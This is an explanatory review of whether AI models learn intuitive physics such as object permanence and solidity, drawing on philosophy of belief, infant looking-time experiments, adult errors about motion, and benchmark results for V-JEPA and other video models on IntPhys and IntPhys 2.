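# Whether AI systems can acquire and reliably apply basic beliefs and rules about the physical world

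## What would count as a belief or a rule about the physical world?

Intuitive physics is the set of everyday, untaught expectations that people have about objects, such as that they continue to exist when out of sight, that solid objects do not pass through each other, and that a dropped cup falls. Researchers in artificial intelligence ask whether systems that learn from text, images and video acquire similar expectations, and whether they apply them in situations unlike those in their training data. The answer affects how far people can trust a robot or a driving system in unfamiliar situations. A correct prediction is not enough to show that a system has these expectations, because very different procedures can produce the same prediction.

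Suppose a ball rolls along a table at half a metre per second, passes behind a screen one metre wide, and comes out the other side two seconds later. Three programs predict this correctly. The first, a matcher, searches its stored clips for the one that looks most like the present one and copies its ending. The second, a curve-fitter, measures the visible part of the ball's path and extends the curve past the screen. The third, a tracker, estimates the ball's mass, position and velocity, and continually updates them by the laws of motion, whether or not the ball is visible.

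On clips like this one, all three predict correctly. If the ball rolls at two metres per second, faster than in any stored clip, the curve-fitter and the tracker still give the right answer, half a second, but the matcher copies a slower clip and predicts too late a time. Now suppose a second ball, three times as heavy, is at rest on the table, and the screen comes down in front of it before the rolling ball arrives. The curve-fitter still predicts that the light ball will come out on the far side. In fact, if the balls meet head-on and lose no energy, and ignoring friction and spin, the light ball bounces back and reappears where it went in, while the heavy ball rolls out on the far side, both at half the light ball's original speed. Only the tracker gets this right, because it stored a value for mass, which had made no difference to any earlier prediction.

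A regularity is a pattern in the data, such as "balls that go in on the left come out on the right". A heuristic is a shortcut, such as extending the curve, that gives right answers on familiar cases without representing the law behind them. A law specifies how one state of the world leads to the next. A state is the set of facts at one moment that determine what happens afterwards, here the masses, positions and velocities. A world model is a set of possible states, with rules for how they change and what an observer would see in each. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), such a model need only represent what prediction and control require. The fast ball and the concealed heavy ball are out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the training data in some relevant way.

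*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast from the history of astronomy. Kepler's ellipses predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but they did not explain the orbits or help with other problems. Newton's laws yield both the ellipses and the forces. In the paper's notation, a world model includes a mapping φ from each input x to a state φ(x), and a set of data is consistent with the model if a single function g gives every output y as g(φ(x)). So two clips with the same masses, positions and velocities must get the same answer to any question that depends only on the state, whatever the colour of the ball. The matcher can break this requirement because it may match a red ball and a blue one to different stored clips.

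### The systems and their training

Developers train a language model on text. They give it the opening of a passage, have it assign probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust its parameters so that the real next token would get a higher probability (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). A later stage, often based on human ratings, trains the model to give answers that people prefer.

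A vision-language model also takes images or video. Developers typically attach a network that converts pictures into inputs a language model can use, and train the combination on pictures paired with text. A latent predictor, such as Meta's V-JEPA, learns from video with parts masked out. It predicts an abstract summary of the missing part, computed by a companion network, rather than the pixels. Video generators produce the pixels themselves. Many learn by removing artificial noise from real clips, usually guided by a caption, and can then turn noise into new video from a text prompt, an image or earlier frames.

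A robot controller converts camera images and joint readings into motor commands. Engineers train it on recordings of people operating the robot, or by trial and error with a reward for success. Some controllers work alongside a model trained to predict the environment. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) made this design influential. In that paper, a large network first learned to model the environment, and a small controller then learned its task using that model.

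None of these training goals includes a law of physics, but some researchers think models learn the laws anyway. *WoW* (2025), which presents a predictive model for robots, holds that minimising prediction error "compels the model to internalize physical laws, object permanence, and causal relationships". "Compels" is too strong, because if the training clips show only single balls at moderate speeds, the matcher and the curve-fitter can reduce the error about as far as the tracker can. Shortcuts produce larger errors when the data are more varied, so the claim may well hold for some models and some data, but it needs testing each time.

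### When a system holds a belief

Whether the tracker believes that the ball is still behind the screen depends on what counts as a belief. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives a permissive criterion, under which a believer is "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". The strategy is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The criterion places no requirements on the system's internal workings. Dennett applied the strategy to chess computers, clams and even thermostats.

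Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each language model 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. From some of a model's answers they inferred its degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. None of the three domains is physical, but researchers could fairly easily use the same method to study beliefs about whether a stack of blocks will stand.

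Behaviour is limited as evidence of belief because, on ordinary clips, assuming that a program "believes the ball is still rolling behind the screen" predicts the outputs of both the curve-fitter and the tracker. Dennett's criterion requires such assumptions to predict behaviour "voluminously", so it separates the two programs only if someone samples a wide enough range of what they do.

Other accounts also consider a system's internal states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind broadly accept that believing something involves having a representation of it that plays the right part in inference and action. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) similarly require that, for a network to have a world model, some simple function can recover the state of the world from the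 network's internal activity. They point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game. Researchers usually test for a world model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to find out what information they carry.

The standard demonstration uses the board game Othello, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) base much of their argument in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* on it. Researchers trained a language model on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the board or the rules. Using probes, they could determine from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also edit the activations and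 check whether the model's moves change to fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires.

Dispositional and functional accounts fall between these positions. A functionalist identifies a belief by its typical causes, such as perception, and its typical effects, such as leading to action when combined with a desire. According to the Stanford entry, someone who believes something is disposed, among other things, to show surprise if it turns out to be false. This gives some philosophical support to experiments that show an infant or a video model an impossible event and measure how strongly it reacts.

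### Four requirements, and an objection

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal representation in a language model must meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe decodes be mostly true on matters where the model ought to know the answer, but it is a weak test by itself. One published probe sorted common facts from falsehoods with over 80 per cent accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence requires that the verdict stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not ("the cup is to the right of the dog", "the dog is to the left of the cup"), and that verdicts combine logically. Uniformity requires that one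 decoding method work across subjects, from the sizes of numbers to the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that models fail this test, since even positively and negatively worded statements about cities seem to have different internal markers of truth.

The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was relying on that representation.

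A belief in solidity that met all four requirements would be right about walls and tabletops, hold when the question is reworded, have the same internal form for cars as for marbles, and affect what the model predicts. For a system that handles no sentences, such as a video model, accuracy and use apply directly, but coherence has to become something like agreement between two camera angles on one event. Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability over time open, and others have since studied it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models keep basic commitments under conversational pressure. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, devised a measure of belief depth.

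A common objection is that language models only report other people's beliefs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the related argument that training consists entirely of predicting tokens, so any beliefs a model has must be about correlations between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein think this kind of argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favours reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which add stored sentences about observations and plans to a language model, have beliefs on a wide range of philosophical accounts. This argument supports attributing beliefs to agents more than to a language model alone.

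These replies show that a text predictor could have beliefs about the world, but not that any particular one does. They also don't answer a stronger version of the objection. As Herrmann and Levinstein themselves note, "true" and "believed by most Westerners" pick out nearly the same sentences in any usable test set, so a probe for truth may have found a record of common opinion instead. Physics offers unusually good ways to distinguish the two, because a model can be tested on questions that most people get wrong and on invented worlds whose laws nobody has described. The objection is also much weaker for a latent predictor trained on raw video, because it has no one's statements to repeat.

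### Why a run of right answers fits many rules

*Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) sets out a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in 1982. A person who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions. The person's settled dispositions don't rule out quus either, because they are also finite, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition just beyond them.

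In a physical counterpart, a ball moving at speed v passes behind a screen of width w. Under one rule, the ball emerges after w/v seconds. Under a rival rule, it emerges after w/v seconds if its speed is below two metres per second, and after five seconds otherwise. If the ball in every clip moves slower than two metres per second, a perfect score on a million clips supports both rules equally.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes from the same puzzle that a machine whose outputs match addition is still not following the rule, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can correct and justify what one does. Whatever its merits for the meaning of words, this view matters less for physical predictions, because the correct answer depends on where the ball actually comes out and not on a community's judgment. The open question is what function the system computes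 outside the range that anyone has checked.

Evidence therefore has to come from new cases, and it matters how far these are from the training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) measured addition in models whose longest training numbers they knew. Accuracy was close to perfect up to that length and collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from the literature moved the collapse to longer numbers, in some cases much longer, but none removed it. They argue that a learner that had the rule should get worse gradually as memory or numerical precision runs short. They also warn that many tests labelled out-of-distribution may be too close to the training data to reveal a collapse. They conclude that success on a finite set of new cases does not prove that a model has the rule. This is logically correct, but in practice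 each well-chosen new case can rule out some rival rules, which is as much as experiments can do in any science.

"Knowing a rule" can also refer to several different abilities. A system may acquire a rule, meaning that something inside it encodes the rule. It may also be able to state the rule, apply it to a familiar case, or apply it reliably across many new cases and changes of wording. People can have one of these abilities without another. A billiards player judges rebounds without an equation, and a student who can recite the conservation of momentum may still misjudge a collision. Barman and colleagues tested two of these abilities separately. They took 214 school arithmetic problems, paired each with a variant that kept the structure but changed the story and the numbers, and asked models both to write out the general function and to apply it to the variant. A model that succeeds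 at the first task but fails at the second has a fault in application, which a single score for final answers would conceal.

### Three kinds of evidence

Behaviour is what a system predicts, draws, says or does. It is the easiest evidence to collect and often the only kind outsiders can get from a closed commercial system. On familiar cases, however, researchers cannot use it to distinguish a system that matches the case to similar examples from one that tracks what is physically happening.

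Evidence about internal representation comes from probes and from edits to a model's activations. Li and colleagues add that finding a state inside a network does not show that the network learned it if an equally simple function could read that state straight from the input. This condition matters especially for video. A ball's position can be read almost directly from the pixels of one frame, but its velocity takes at least two frames, and its mass may not be visible at all, so a probe that recovers mass gives stronger evidence of learning.

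Extrapolation is how a model behaves on cases outside its training distribution, preferably ones where the candidate rules predict different outcomes, like the heavy ball behind the screen. Vafa and colleagues formalised this as a test that gives a trained model a small new dataset and checks whether the model extends the data according to the underlying state. A pass is harder to explain by shortcuts than a high score on familiar clips, but it covers only the kinds of extrapolation the experimenter thought to test.

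## What do people know about how objects behave, and how reliable is it?

Researchers usually judge a machine's intuitive physics against people's, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Infants a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, but many university students draw the wrong path for a ball leaving a curved tube. Both results depend heavily on how the experimenter designs the task.

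### The infant experiments

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants lack object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when hidden, until about nine months. Younger infants he watched would not lift a cloth to get a toy they had just seen it cover, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. But the search requires coordinating these two actions, and infants only begin to combine actions in this way at around nine months. A younger infant might know where the toy is but be unable to organise the search.

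*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) avoided the problem by measuring only how long infants looked. The 21 infants were five months and 12 days old on average. Each sat on a parent's lap, facing a wooden screen that swung up from the floor like a drawbridge. In the habituation phase, the screen moved back and forth through 180 degrees with nothing behind it, until the infant's looking time had fallen by at least half. (Some later studies instead use familiarisation, a fixed number of such trials.) The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen, in plain view, and alternated two test events.

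In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, apparently through the box, and revealed the box intact when it came back. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror, switching the lights to replace the infant's view of the first screen with a view of an identical screen that had no box in its way. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after two minutes. The observers who timed the infant's looking could not see the events.

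An infant who does not expect the hidden box to persist should look longer at the possible event, because the 120-degree swing is new and the 180-degree swing is familiar. An infant who expects the box to persist and block the screen should look longer at the impossible event. The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials. In a control experiment, 22 other infants saw the same movements with the box off to one side and showed no overall preference. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) found the effect again at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among infants who habituated quickly.

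Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues extended the method to other principles in *Origins of knowledge* (1992). In one of their experiments, described by Perez and Feigenson (2022), infants aged two and a half months saw a ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. The screen then lifted to show the ball at rest either in front of the wall or beyond it. Infants looked longer when the ball was beyond the wall.

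Across the experiments, infants reacted to violations of continuity and solidity, but not to violations of gravity or inertia. A follow-up by Spelke, Katz and colleagues, *Early knowledge of object motion* (1994), found that infants of six and ten months expected a hidden object to take a connected, unobstructed path, but infants of four and six months did not expect it to keep moving smoothly. In Kim and Spelke's *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* (1992), seven-month-olds, but not five-month-olds, were sensitive to how a ball should speed up or slow down on a slope. Infants' early expectations therefore cover whether an object still exists and what can block it, but little about how it will fall.

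Spelke took these results as evidence of "core knowledge", a small set of early principles that later learning builds on. According to Spelke (1994), a creature knows something if it systematically uses that knowledge to infer what it cannot perceive. By that standard, the tracker in the rolling-balls example has knowledge, and so does an infant who expects a hidden box to stop a screen.

### Does looking time measure an expectation?

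Critics reply that infants may look longer at a display because it is more interesting to watch. The impossible drawbridge event, for example, contains more movement than the possible one. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, habituated each of 36 infants to one of three screen events, two with a block and one without, then tested every infant on all three events and a fourth. They concluded that preferences for novel and familiar displays explained the looking times. Sirois and Jackson (2012) habituated some infants to the 120-degree swing and others to the 180-degree one. They reproduced the original effect but also found that infants looked longer at any 180-degree swing and at any event with a box, whether or not the event was possible.

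Researchers can get around such preferences by measuring pupil size, because pupils widen with mental effort and surprise as well as in dim light. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020) showed infants an animated toy that moved into an open door frame and either stopped there or carried on out of sight. The door closed for two seconds and then opened on an empty frame. The final picture was the same in both cases, but it was unexpected only if the toy had stopped in the frame. The 19 infants aged 18 months had larger pupils when the toy should have been there, while the 28 infants aged ten months showed no difference.

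This is stronger evidence that 18-month-olds have the expectation than that ten-month-olds lack it. A direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between the two ages (p = 0.07). The experiment also had no familiarisation phase, so the younger infants may not have realised that the toy's location mattered. Pätzold and Liszkowski themselves suggest that young infants can represent hidden objects but do not do so automatically, and they cite experiments in which six-month-olds reach for objects in the dark.

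Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, directly separated the effects of novelty and surprise, though with only 20 infants. The six-month-olds had grown used to seeing a hand put a toy, such as a snail, behind a screen that then dropped to reveal the snail. For half of them, the hand now hid a toy hedgehog and the screen dropped to reveal the hedgehog, which was new but possible. For the others, the hand hid the snail and the screen dropped to reveal the hedgehog. Looking time rose equally in both groups, but glances at the parent rose only in the group that saw the switch. The infants therefore detected the switch, but looking time alone would not have shown it.

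The best evidence on the method as a whole is a meta-analysis by Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. It pools 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. Within each study, the researchers measured the response to novelty as the rise in looking time from the last habituation trial to the expected event, and the response to surprise as the further rise from the expected event to the unexpected one. Infants looked about 25 per cent longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, or a little under a third of the typical spread between infants. Correcting for unpublished null results reduced it to between 0.17 and 0.23.

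The two responses also varied independently. Infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to novelty but no more strongly to surprise, which is hard to explain if surprise is just additional novelty. The analysis is limited, however, because many of its 76 studies concern expectations about people's actions, and it includes neither the 1985 nor the 1992 paper.

It is also reasonable to be cautious about single infant findings, because large replications have failed to reproduce some famous ones. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, a study of social preferences rather than physical knowledge, found that 49 per cent of infants across 37 laboratories preferred a helpful character to an obstructive one, which is no different from chance. *Amazed or Amused* (2026) tested how 88 six-month-olds responded to physical events at home, and its results were mixed. The infants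 looked at impossible events more often than at possible ones, though not for longer, and were more likely to reach towards them.

Infants' behaviour after a surprise is harder to explain as a preference for movement. As Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) recount in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, infants who have seen a ball pass through a wall tend to bang the ball, and those who have seen it float tend to drop it. Those who saw it pass through the wall stop exploring if they learn that the wall has an archway. These infants seem to be using an expectation as well as noticing that something is odd.

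Even so, children do not always use this expectation. *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) turned the 1992 experiment into a prediction task, and two-year-olds failed it. Kim and Spelke (1999) point to a similar inconsistency with inertia. Infants reaching for a visible moving object aim ahead of it, as inertia requires, but their looking shows no such expectation about an object that passes out of sight.

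### What adults get wrong

Adults show the same kind of gap. For *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980), Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green gave university students drawings of curved tubes seen from above and asked them to draw the path of a ball shot out of the end. Once the ball leaves the tube, nothing pushes it sideways, so it travels in a straight line. About a third of the students drew a curved path for a simple C-shaped tube, and about half did for a spiral one. Many of the students who drew curved paths had taken physics courses.

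People also often misjudge how dropped objects fall. If someone walking forward lets go of a ball, the ball keeps the walker's forward speed as it falls and lands ahead of where it was released. *Intuitive Physics* (McCloskey, 1983) reported that 45 per cent of students knew this, 49 per cent thought the ball would fall straight down, and 6 per cent thought it would travel backwards. McCloskey argued that many people hold something like the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out.

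People make fewer errors on some versions of a task than on others. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found that people were better at recognising the correct path in an animation than in a still drawing. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) found that people predicted the path of water leaving a curved hose more accurately than the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, although the physics is the same. If people applied a general belief in impetus, they should make the same mistake in both cases. They seem instead to rely on familiar cases when they have them, and on a faulty rule when they do not.

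### Simulation with noisy inputs

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people judge everyday scenes by running a rough physical simulation in their heads. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, their model first estimates each block's position, with a random error added because vision is imprecise. It then runs approximate laws of motion forward, sometimes with a small random push, and records the fraction of blocks that fall. After several runs, each with fresh errors, it averages the results:

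judgment = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / k

Here k is the number of runs and fᵢ is the fraction that fell in run i. Suppose a single block overhangs a shelf, with its centre of gravity one centimetre inside the edge. Under exact physics, the block would not fall. If the error in its perceived position has a standard deviation of one centimetre, it falls in about 16 per cent of runs, so the model predicts some risk.

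People judge precarious towers in much the same way. The noisy model works like the tracker in the rolling-ball example, but with imprecise visual information. Across 60 towers, its judgments correlated with people's at 0.92, compared with 0.64 for a model with exact physics. It needed only a handful of simulation runs per judgment to fit the data. The same simulator could predict which way a tower would fall, or what would happen if some blocks were heavier, without separate training for each question.

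Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, objected that such successes come from a favourable choice of tasks, and that people do badly on closely related ones, such as balance problems. The curved tubes are also hard for the theory to explain, since no amount of uncertainty about a ball's position would make people expect it to follow a curve. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018) replied that different tasks draw on different knowledge. In their experiments, people catching a ball released from a swinging pendulum acted largely in line with the correct physics, but they often drew the ball's path wrongly.

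*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, 2020) challenges the simulation account more directly. It reports that people sometimes rate two physical events together as more likely than one of the two alone. Counting simulated outcomes cannot produce this error, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. Bass and colleagues (2022) replied that people may simulate only part of a scene at a time, which could produce the error. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theorist can now choose which parts people simulate as well as how much noise to add. The simulation account best describes quick judgments about visible, familiar scenes.

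### Which human standard suits a machine?

The infant experiments on object permanence and solidity provide a good test design but no passing score. A 25 per cent average increase in looking time shows that a group of infants distinguishes two events, but not how often one infant would tell a possible event from an impossible one. A model that does so 80 per cent of the time therefore cannot be placed above or below "infant level". Ordinary adults are a better comparison because they rarely doubt that a box behind a screen is still there, and machine benchmarks usually report adult scores for this reason.

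A model's quantitative predictions about towers, collisions and other scenes should be compared with either people's judgments or real outcomes, depending on the purpose. A psychologist who wants to know whether the model works as people do should check whether it makes the same errors, including expecting precarious towers to fall more often than they do. If an engineer needs to know whether a robot's stack of blocks will stand, the right comparison is with what the blocks do.

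When an AI system states a physical law, the law should be judged by the strictest standard, physics itself. If half of a group of students wrongly draw an object's path as a curve, the same answer is still unacceptable from a machine. The students' mistakes still make useful test questions, because a language model that repeats them has probably learned what people commonly say about motion rather than how things move.

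## Do models that watch video learn that objects persist and are solid?

Latent predictors such as V-JEPA are the most closely studied models that learn from raw video. They distinguish possible events from impossible ones almost perfectly on simple animated scenes, but do little better than chance on realistic ones. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the high scores on simple scenes depend less on hidden objects than first appeared.

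### How a latent predictor learns, and how researchers score its surprise

V-JEPA has two main parts. An encoder turns a video clip into a grid of number lists, each summarising a small patch of the picture over two frames. A predictor fills in the summaries of patches that the encoder did not receive. During training, software blanks out large blocks of each clip, usually the same area in every frame, and passes the rest to the encoder. A companion encoder receives the whole clip and supplies the correct summaries of the missing parts. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the quantity that training reduces, which in simplified notation is:

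error = | p(f(visible part)) − g(hidden part) |

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor and g is the companion encoder, which is a slowly updated average of the encoder's earlier versions. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two summaries. If the encoder could freely change the targets as well as the predictions, training might bring the error to zero by giving every clip the same summary. The slow update helps prevent this. Because the targets are summaries rather than pixels, the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

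To measure surprise, researchers stop the training and give the model the first few frames of a test video. The predictor produces a summary of the frames that should follow, and the researchers compare it with the encoder's summary of the frames that do follow:

S(t) = | predicted summary − actual summary |

They repeat this from many starting points in the video and use either the average or the highest value as the surprise score. In a violation-of-expectation test, the model gets a pair right if the impossible video scores higher than the possible one, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

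Surprise scores differ only slightly between the possible and impossible videos in a pair. On one set of animations, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.56 for possible videos and only about 0.008, or 1.4 per cent, higher for their impossible counterparts. Most of the score reflects how hard a scene is to predict, regardless of whether its events are physically possible. Researchers therefore match the two videos closely, because even a small unintended difference between them can decide the result.

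### Near-perfect scores on simple animations

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three collections of videos that it had not seen in training. IntPhys uses simple animations to test whether objects persist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. GRASP is also simulated and covers more properties, including gravity, support and collision. InfLevel-lab consists of films of real objects. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab.

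The comparison models were VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, and two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to say in writing which of two videos broke the laws of physics. As a control, Garrido and colleagues tested 20 copies of V-JEPA with random, untrained weights. An untrained network has learned nothing, so if it scores above 50 per cent, the paired videos must differ in some way unrelated to physics. Only the trained V-JEPA clearly beat the untrained networks on all three collections.

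The researchers trained a smaller V-JEPA five times to check that the results were stable, and its success depended on the principle tested. In tests of object permanence, it scored 86 per cent on IntPhys, against 51 per cent for untrained networks, and 71 per cent on GRASP, against 54 per cent. In GRASP's test of whether unsupported objects fall, it scored 98 per cent, against 58 per cent for the untrained networks. It showed no statistically significant gain over them on solidity or collision.

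V-JEPA also showed no gain on solidity in InfLevel-lab, but that is weak evidence about whether it learned solidity. The test requires remembering an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a container has a bottom, and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time. Limited memory is a less obvious explanation for the GRASP result. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model may receive too few frames per second to follow a collision, or that collisions may be too rare in its training videos. Either way, their evidence is much stronger for persistence than for solidity.

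In the same experiments, a model trained on only 128 hours of unique tutorial video, replayed many times, still scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys principle. A model with 115 million parameters, small by current standards, scored above 85 per cent, but a model trained on short clips of hands moving objects scored close to chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics through general learning, without the innate "core knowledge" that Spelke attributes to infants, and that the key is to predict summaries instead of pixels.

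They also compared the largest V-JEPA with paid online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. On the private IntPhys test set, the model chose wrongly in fewer than 0.3 per cent of pairs for each principle, while people's error rates ranged from 12.5 to 30 per cent. When the model had to rank videos from different scenes, without matched pairs, its error rates rose to between 19 and 30 per cent, still slightly better than people's. The model may have outperformed people on the matched pairs because it is better at physics, but it may also have responded to something in those videos that people don't use.

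### Realistic scenes bring the scores back to chance

Later in 2025, a group that included several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a video game engine to make 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, textures and shadows. The videos test permanence, immutability (objects keep their form), continuity and solidity. In all of them, an obstacle in the scene or the movement of the camera hides the object for a while.

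Each scene comes as a set of four videos. In one, a silver ball rolls down a path, hits a brick and changes course. In another, the ball continues on its path as if the brick were absent. The other two videos show the same two trajectories without the brick, so continuing is now possible and changing course is impossible. A model therefore cannot succeed simply by favoring one kind of motion.

Three people rated the plausibility of each video, after watching ten videos of possible events to get used to the graphics. Their majority verdict was right 96 per cent of the time on the main set, and 92 per cent on a held-out set whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep private. Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for each model and reported the best. These are the main results, in per cent correct:

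| System | Output | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | summaries | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | summaries | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | video | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | text | not tested | 53.8 |
| People | ratings | not tested | 96.4 |

V-JEPA's near-perfect score fell to near chance on scenes that people find easy. The scores on the older test, IntPhys, also weaken the claim that predicting summaries is the key. Cosmos-Predict1, an Nvidia model that learns to generate the next stretch of video, reached 85 per cent on that test without being trained to predict summaries.

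Solidity was again a weak point. With a fixed camera, V-JEPA scored 50 per cent on it and V-JEPA 2 scored 46 per cent. V-JEPA 2 had the best single result, 75 per cent on continuity with a moving camera, but scored only 58 per cent on continuity with a fixed camera. Bordes and colleagues warn that these subsets are so small that chance could produce such high scores.

A model may score low on IntPhys 2 even if it has learned the expectation being tested. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, and a model that processes 16 frames at a time must either skip frames, which makes motion jerky, or lose the start of the event. Bordes and colleagues think memory explains part of the drop in scores. The vision-language models in the table also date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show what the newest systems can do.

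Results published since then are better, but still far from human. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026) replaced surprise scores with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations using labelled examples of possible and impossible videos. The probes reached between roughly 55 and 68 per cent on each of the four principles, both for video generators and for encoders such as V-JEPA 2. They had an advantage over surprise scores, which use no labelled examples. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a probe on the largest V-JEPA 2 separated possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos with about 58 per cent accuracy, while a similar probe sorted videos into four classes by appearance with about 98 per cent accuracy. The two tasks are not equally hard, so the figures are not directly comparable, but appearance is clearly much easier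 to read from the model's activations than physical possibility.

### Does it help to train on what children see?

Infants respond to violations of object permanence within months of birth, after far less visual input than V-JEPA 2 has processed. Perhaps they learn from better material. A small child sees the same cups and toys up close every day, whereas internet videos have cuts, captions and people talking to the camera.

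Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this idea with SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They trained a V-JEPA model on these recordings, and it scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, exactly chance. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 3,600 times as much video, scored 52 per cent. A pixel-predicting model trained on SAYCam scored 53 per cent, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54 per cent.

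Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and that models may also need information about the viewer's own movements and actions. The experiment supports this only weakly, because every model scored near chance, which means the test was too hard to show whether some training videos are better than others. The older IntPhys test would have been more informative, since 128 hours of tutorial videos were enough for a good score on it. The 472 hours of video also amount to less than six weeks of one child's experience, at 12 waking hours a day.

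Su and colleagues also plotted surprise frame by frame, and the curves for possible and impossible videos were very similar in the examples they examined. An average over the whole video can therefore depend on noise. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) addresses this by marking where and when a violation becomes visible and comparing prediction errors only there. It applies this method to models trained on SAYCam and on BabyView, a newer collection of recordings from children's head-mounted cameras. Such a measurement would at least show whether a model's extra surprise occurs at the impossible event or somewhere else in the frame.

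### Surprise at physics, or at unusual motion?

A ball that vanishes and reappears elsewhere violates a physical principle, but it also produces a sudden jump in the image that is rare in natural video. A model could detect the jump without representing the ball as an object. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) makes the broader point that benchmark scores alone cannot fully separate sensitivity to physical structure from a general ability to model change over time.

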